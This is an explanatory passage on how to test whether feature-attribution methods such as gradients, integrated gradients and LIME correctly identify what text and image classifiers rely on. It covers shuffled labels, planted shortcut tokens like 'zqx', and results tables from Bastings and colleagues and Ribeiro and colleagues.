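Researchers can also shuffle the training labels, which destroys the relationship the network is supposed to learn, and leave the training procedure unchanged. The label-permutation test uses this method to measure how accurate a classifier would be by chance. Adebayo and colleagues used it to compare explanations.

Researchers shuffled the training labels of two collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then took the same test pictures and explained the decisions of both these networks and networks trained on the real labels.

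Gradients changed substantially again. With integrated gradients, many signs changed, but the shape of the digit was still easy to see. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who relied on looking at the pictures could mistake an explanation of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

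On text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that BERT's explanations looked quite different after training on shuffled labels, but two measures of explanation quality hardly changed. One was infidelity, which compares the effect of small changes to the input with the effect that the attribution predicts. These findings are consistent because an explanation can accurately describe a classifier that has learned nothing useful.

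This test can show that an explanation method ignores the relationship between texts and labels, but it doesn't give the correct explanation of the classifier trained on shuffled labels. That classifier may have memorised reviews by their unusual words, so "Tuesday" could be the right word to highlight. If the method still ranked "superb" highest, that would be suspicious but not conclusive, since a pretrained model might respond strongly to the word anyway. Researchers need to know which word the classifier uses to find out whether a method highlights the right one.

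### A nonsense word that decides the label

Researchers can create a test where the answer is known by planting a cue in the data. For example, they can take some film reviews and replace each label with one chosen by a coin toss. They then insert the nonsense word "zqx" at a random place in each review, but only if its new label is positive.

A classifier that ignores "zqx" should label only about 50% of new reviews correctly, because the coin tosses are unrelated to the rest of the text. Suppose a trained classifier labels 490 of 500 test reviews correctly. That is more than 21 standard deviations above the 250 expected from guessing, so the classifier must be using "zqx".

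This is a case where accuracy does show what a classifier relies on. It works only because the experimenter has removed every other clue.

We can now check whether the explanations are right. If the classifier labels "The acting zqx is superb" positive and the explanation attributes this mostly to "superb", the explanation is almost certainly wrong. The 98% is an average, so this review could be a rare exception, but deleting "zqx" and running the classifier again would show whether it is.

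The coin tosses are essential because without them a classifier may have more than one way to reach high accuracy. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on dogs and birds that always appeared on different backgrounds. They assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background, because the background was enough for high accuracy. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it could do well using the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so nobody could say what a correct explanation should highlight.

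The labels can be only partly random. If the experimenter keeps each original label with probability r and reverses it otherwise, a classifier that ignores the planted cue can't have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.8, for example, an accuracy well above 80% shows that the classifier uses the cue, though it may also use the original text.

The classifier labels a review negative because "zqx" is absent, but a method that scores only the words present can't highlight a missing one. Zhou and colleagues made the same point about pictures. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a classifier may use only the top. They therefore count highlighting as correct anywhere a planted mark could have appeared.

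### Planted words in real reviews

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a more realistic version on text classifiers. They kept the original texts and labels of three collections (SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not) and added 20% more examples with planted tokens. They made each extra example by copying a text, inserting the tokens, and setting the label according to one of three rules:

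| Rule | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | Which of two special tokens is present |
| Token in context | Which of the two is present, but only if a third special token is there as well |
| Ordered pair | Which of the two tokens comes first |

The researchers then trained a BERT model and an LSTM on each combination of collection and rule. On test texts that all contained the planted tokens, every model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original texts were 50% accurate on the same texts. These figures show that the new models relied on the planted tokens and the rest of the text didn't help. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models could still classify ordinary texts.

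Mixing in ordinary texts also prevents a classifier from using only one of the two single tokens. A classifier that ignored the token for "negative" would judge the reviews containing it by their sentiment, as it does ordinary reviews. It would get about half of them wrong, because the researchers chose the rule's label without regard to sentiment.

The score for an explanation method is its precision. For a rule with one relevant token, this is how often that token has the highest score. For a rule with two, it is the share of the top two places that the planted tokens occupy. These are the results for IMDb:

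| Explanation method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
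| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

All these classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on texts with the planted tokens, but the precision of their explanations ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. Near-perfect accuracy therefore does not guarantee a correct explanation, even when the accuracy proves which words the classifier uses.

The first two rows use the same gradients. A word's gradient is a vector, and the methods differ only in whether they reduce it to its length or to the average of its entries, where positive and negative numbers cancel. For BERT and a single token, the precision was 0.99 with the length and 0.41 with the average.

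Other settings also had large effects on precision. The integrated gradients in the table start from a placeholder token that stands for a missing or unknown word. Starting instead from the padding token, which fills empty space, reduced precision for BERT on a single token from 0.99 to 0.28. LIME's precision for BERT on ordered pairs was 0.44 with 100 altered copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000.

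Integrated gradients also show why randomising the weights isn't a sufficient test for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the method's explanations of BERT changed, as they should, when the weights were randomised. But on Bastings and colleagues' BERT models, the method often missed at least one of the planted tokens, even in its best configuration.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for finding simple word cues in BERT, but not in LSTMs. They trained each model only once. Since retraining with a different random seed can change a classifier's explanations, small differences in the table may not be reliable, though the large ones probably are.

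Zhou and colleagues' image experiment gave less encouraging results. They took pictures from pairs of similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered every picture with a positive label, for example by blurring part of it or adding a watermark. They then trained 100 networks on these pictures. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, which they could only do by relying on the alteration, since the labels were random. A perfect explanation would have given all its credit to the altered area. SHAP did best, giving it 69%, but the area covered 40% of the picture on average, so spreading the credit evenly would have given it 40%.

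### Small models that people can read

An experimenter doesn't have to plant anything if the model is simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on decision trees and sparse logistic regression, a model that adds up weights for a small number of words. They trained these models on 1,600 reviews of books or DVDs and limited them to ten words per review, so they could list exactly which words each decision had used.

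LIME also listed ten words per review. On 400 test reviews, its lists included over 90% of the words the models had used, for both kinds of model and both kinds of product. A rival method, which removed words one at a time until the prediction changed, did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect.

This result is strong evidence that LIME can find the right words in such models, but it measures only recall, the share of the relevant words that a method finds. If a tree used three words for a review and LIME found all three, recall would be 100% even if the other seven words on LIME's list were irrelevant. The task also suits LIME because these models respond to which words are present, and LIME's altered copies vary exactly that. BERT also responds to word order and context, and Bastings and colleagues' results suggest that LIME is less reliable on BERT.

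### Whether success carries over to natural reasons

A planted token is an unusually easy target because it always determines the label and never has another meaning. In a natural review, the evidence may be spread over a dozen words that each matter a little and depend on one another. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods on fully synthetic data and models, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive compared with real ones, but argues that they serve as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before they are used.

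With an LSTM trained on IMDb, gradient × input found the planted token every time when the rule used a single token, but its precision was only 0.35 when the rule required two tokens together. We therefore shouldn't assume that success with a single planted token carries over to sarcasm.

Some natural cues closely resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite two studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the other words, and their order matters, much as in the rules with two tokens. A method that reliably finds ordered pairs therefore has a reasonable chance of finding ratings. The highlights still wouldn't show how the classifier combines the words, so a reader would have to work out that "3 out of 10" and "10 out of 3" have different effects.

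Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues used much weaker cues. They added ten artificial features to the reviews, each of which appeared in 10% of the training examples in one class and 20% in the other. A classifier using only one of these features would be right just 55% of the time on balanced data. In the test data, the features were equally common in both classes, so they could not help predict the class.

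The researchers then looked for pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. A simulated user, who distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, tried to pick the better classifier. The user chose correctly more often with LIME's explanations than with those from the method that removes words one at a time. So LIME can help with cues that don't determine the label by themselves. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature, and a real reader might not realise that an ordinary-looking word was a shortcut.

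A failure on planted cues is easier to interpret. If an explanation method misses a word that decides the label by itself, we have little reason to trust it to find subtler cues that the same kind of model uses.

Builders can make the test more relevant to their classifier by planting a cue similar to the one they suspect it uses in a copy of their own texts, then training the same type of model on that copy. For example, if they suspect that a review classifier relies on ratings, they could plant pairs of tokens whose order determines the label and use whichever explanation method finds them most often. Because this tests the method on a newly trained model, they would still need to check its explanations of the original classifier separately, such as by editing the highlighted rating to see whether the prediction changes.
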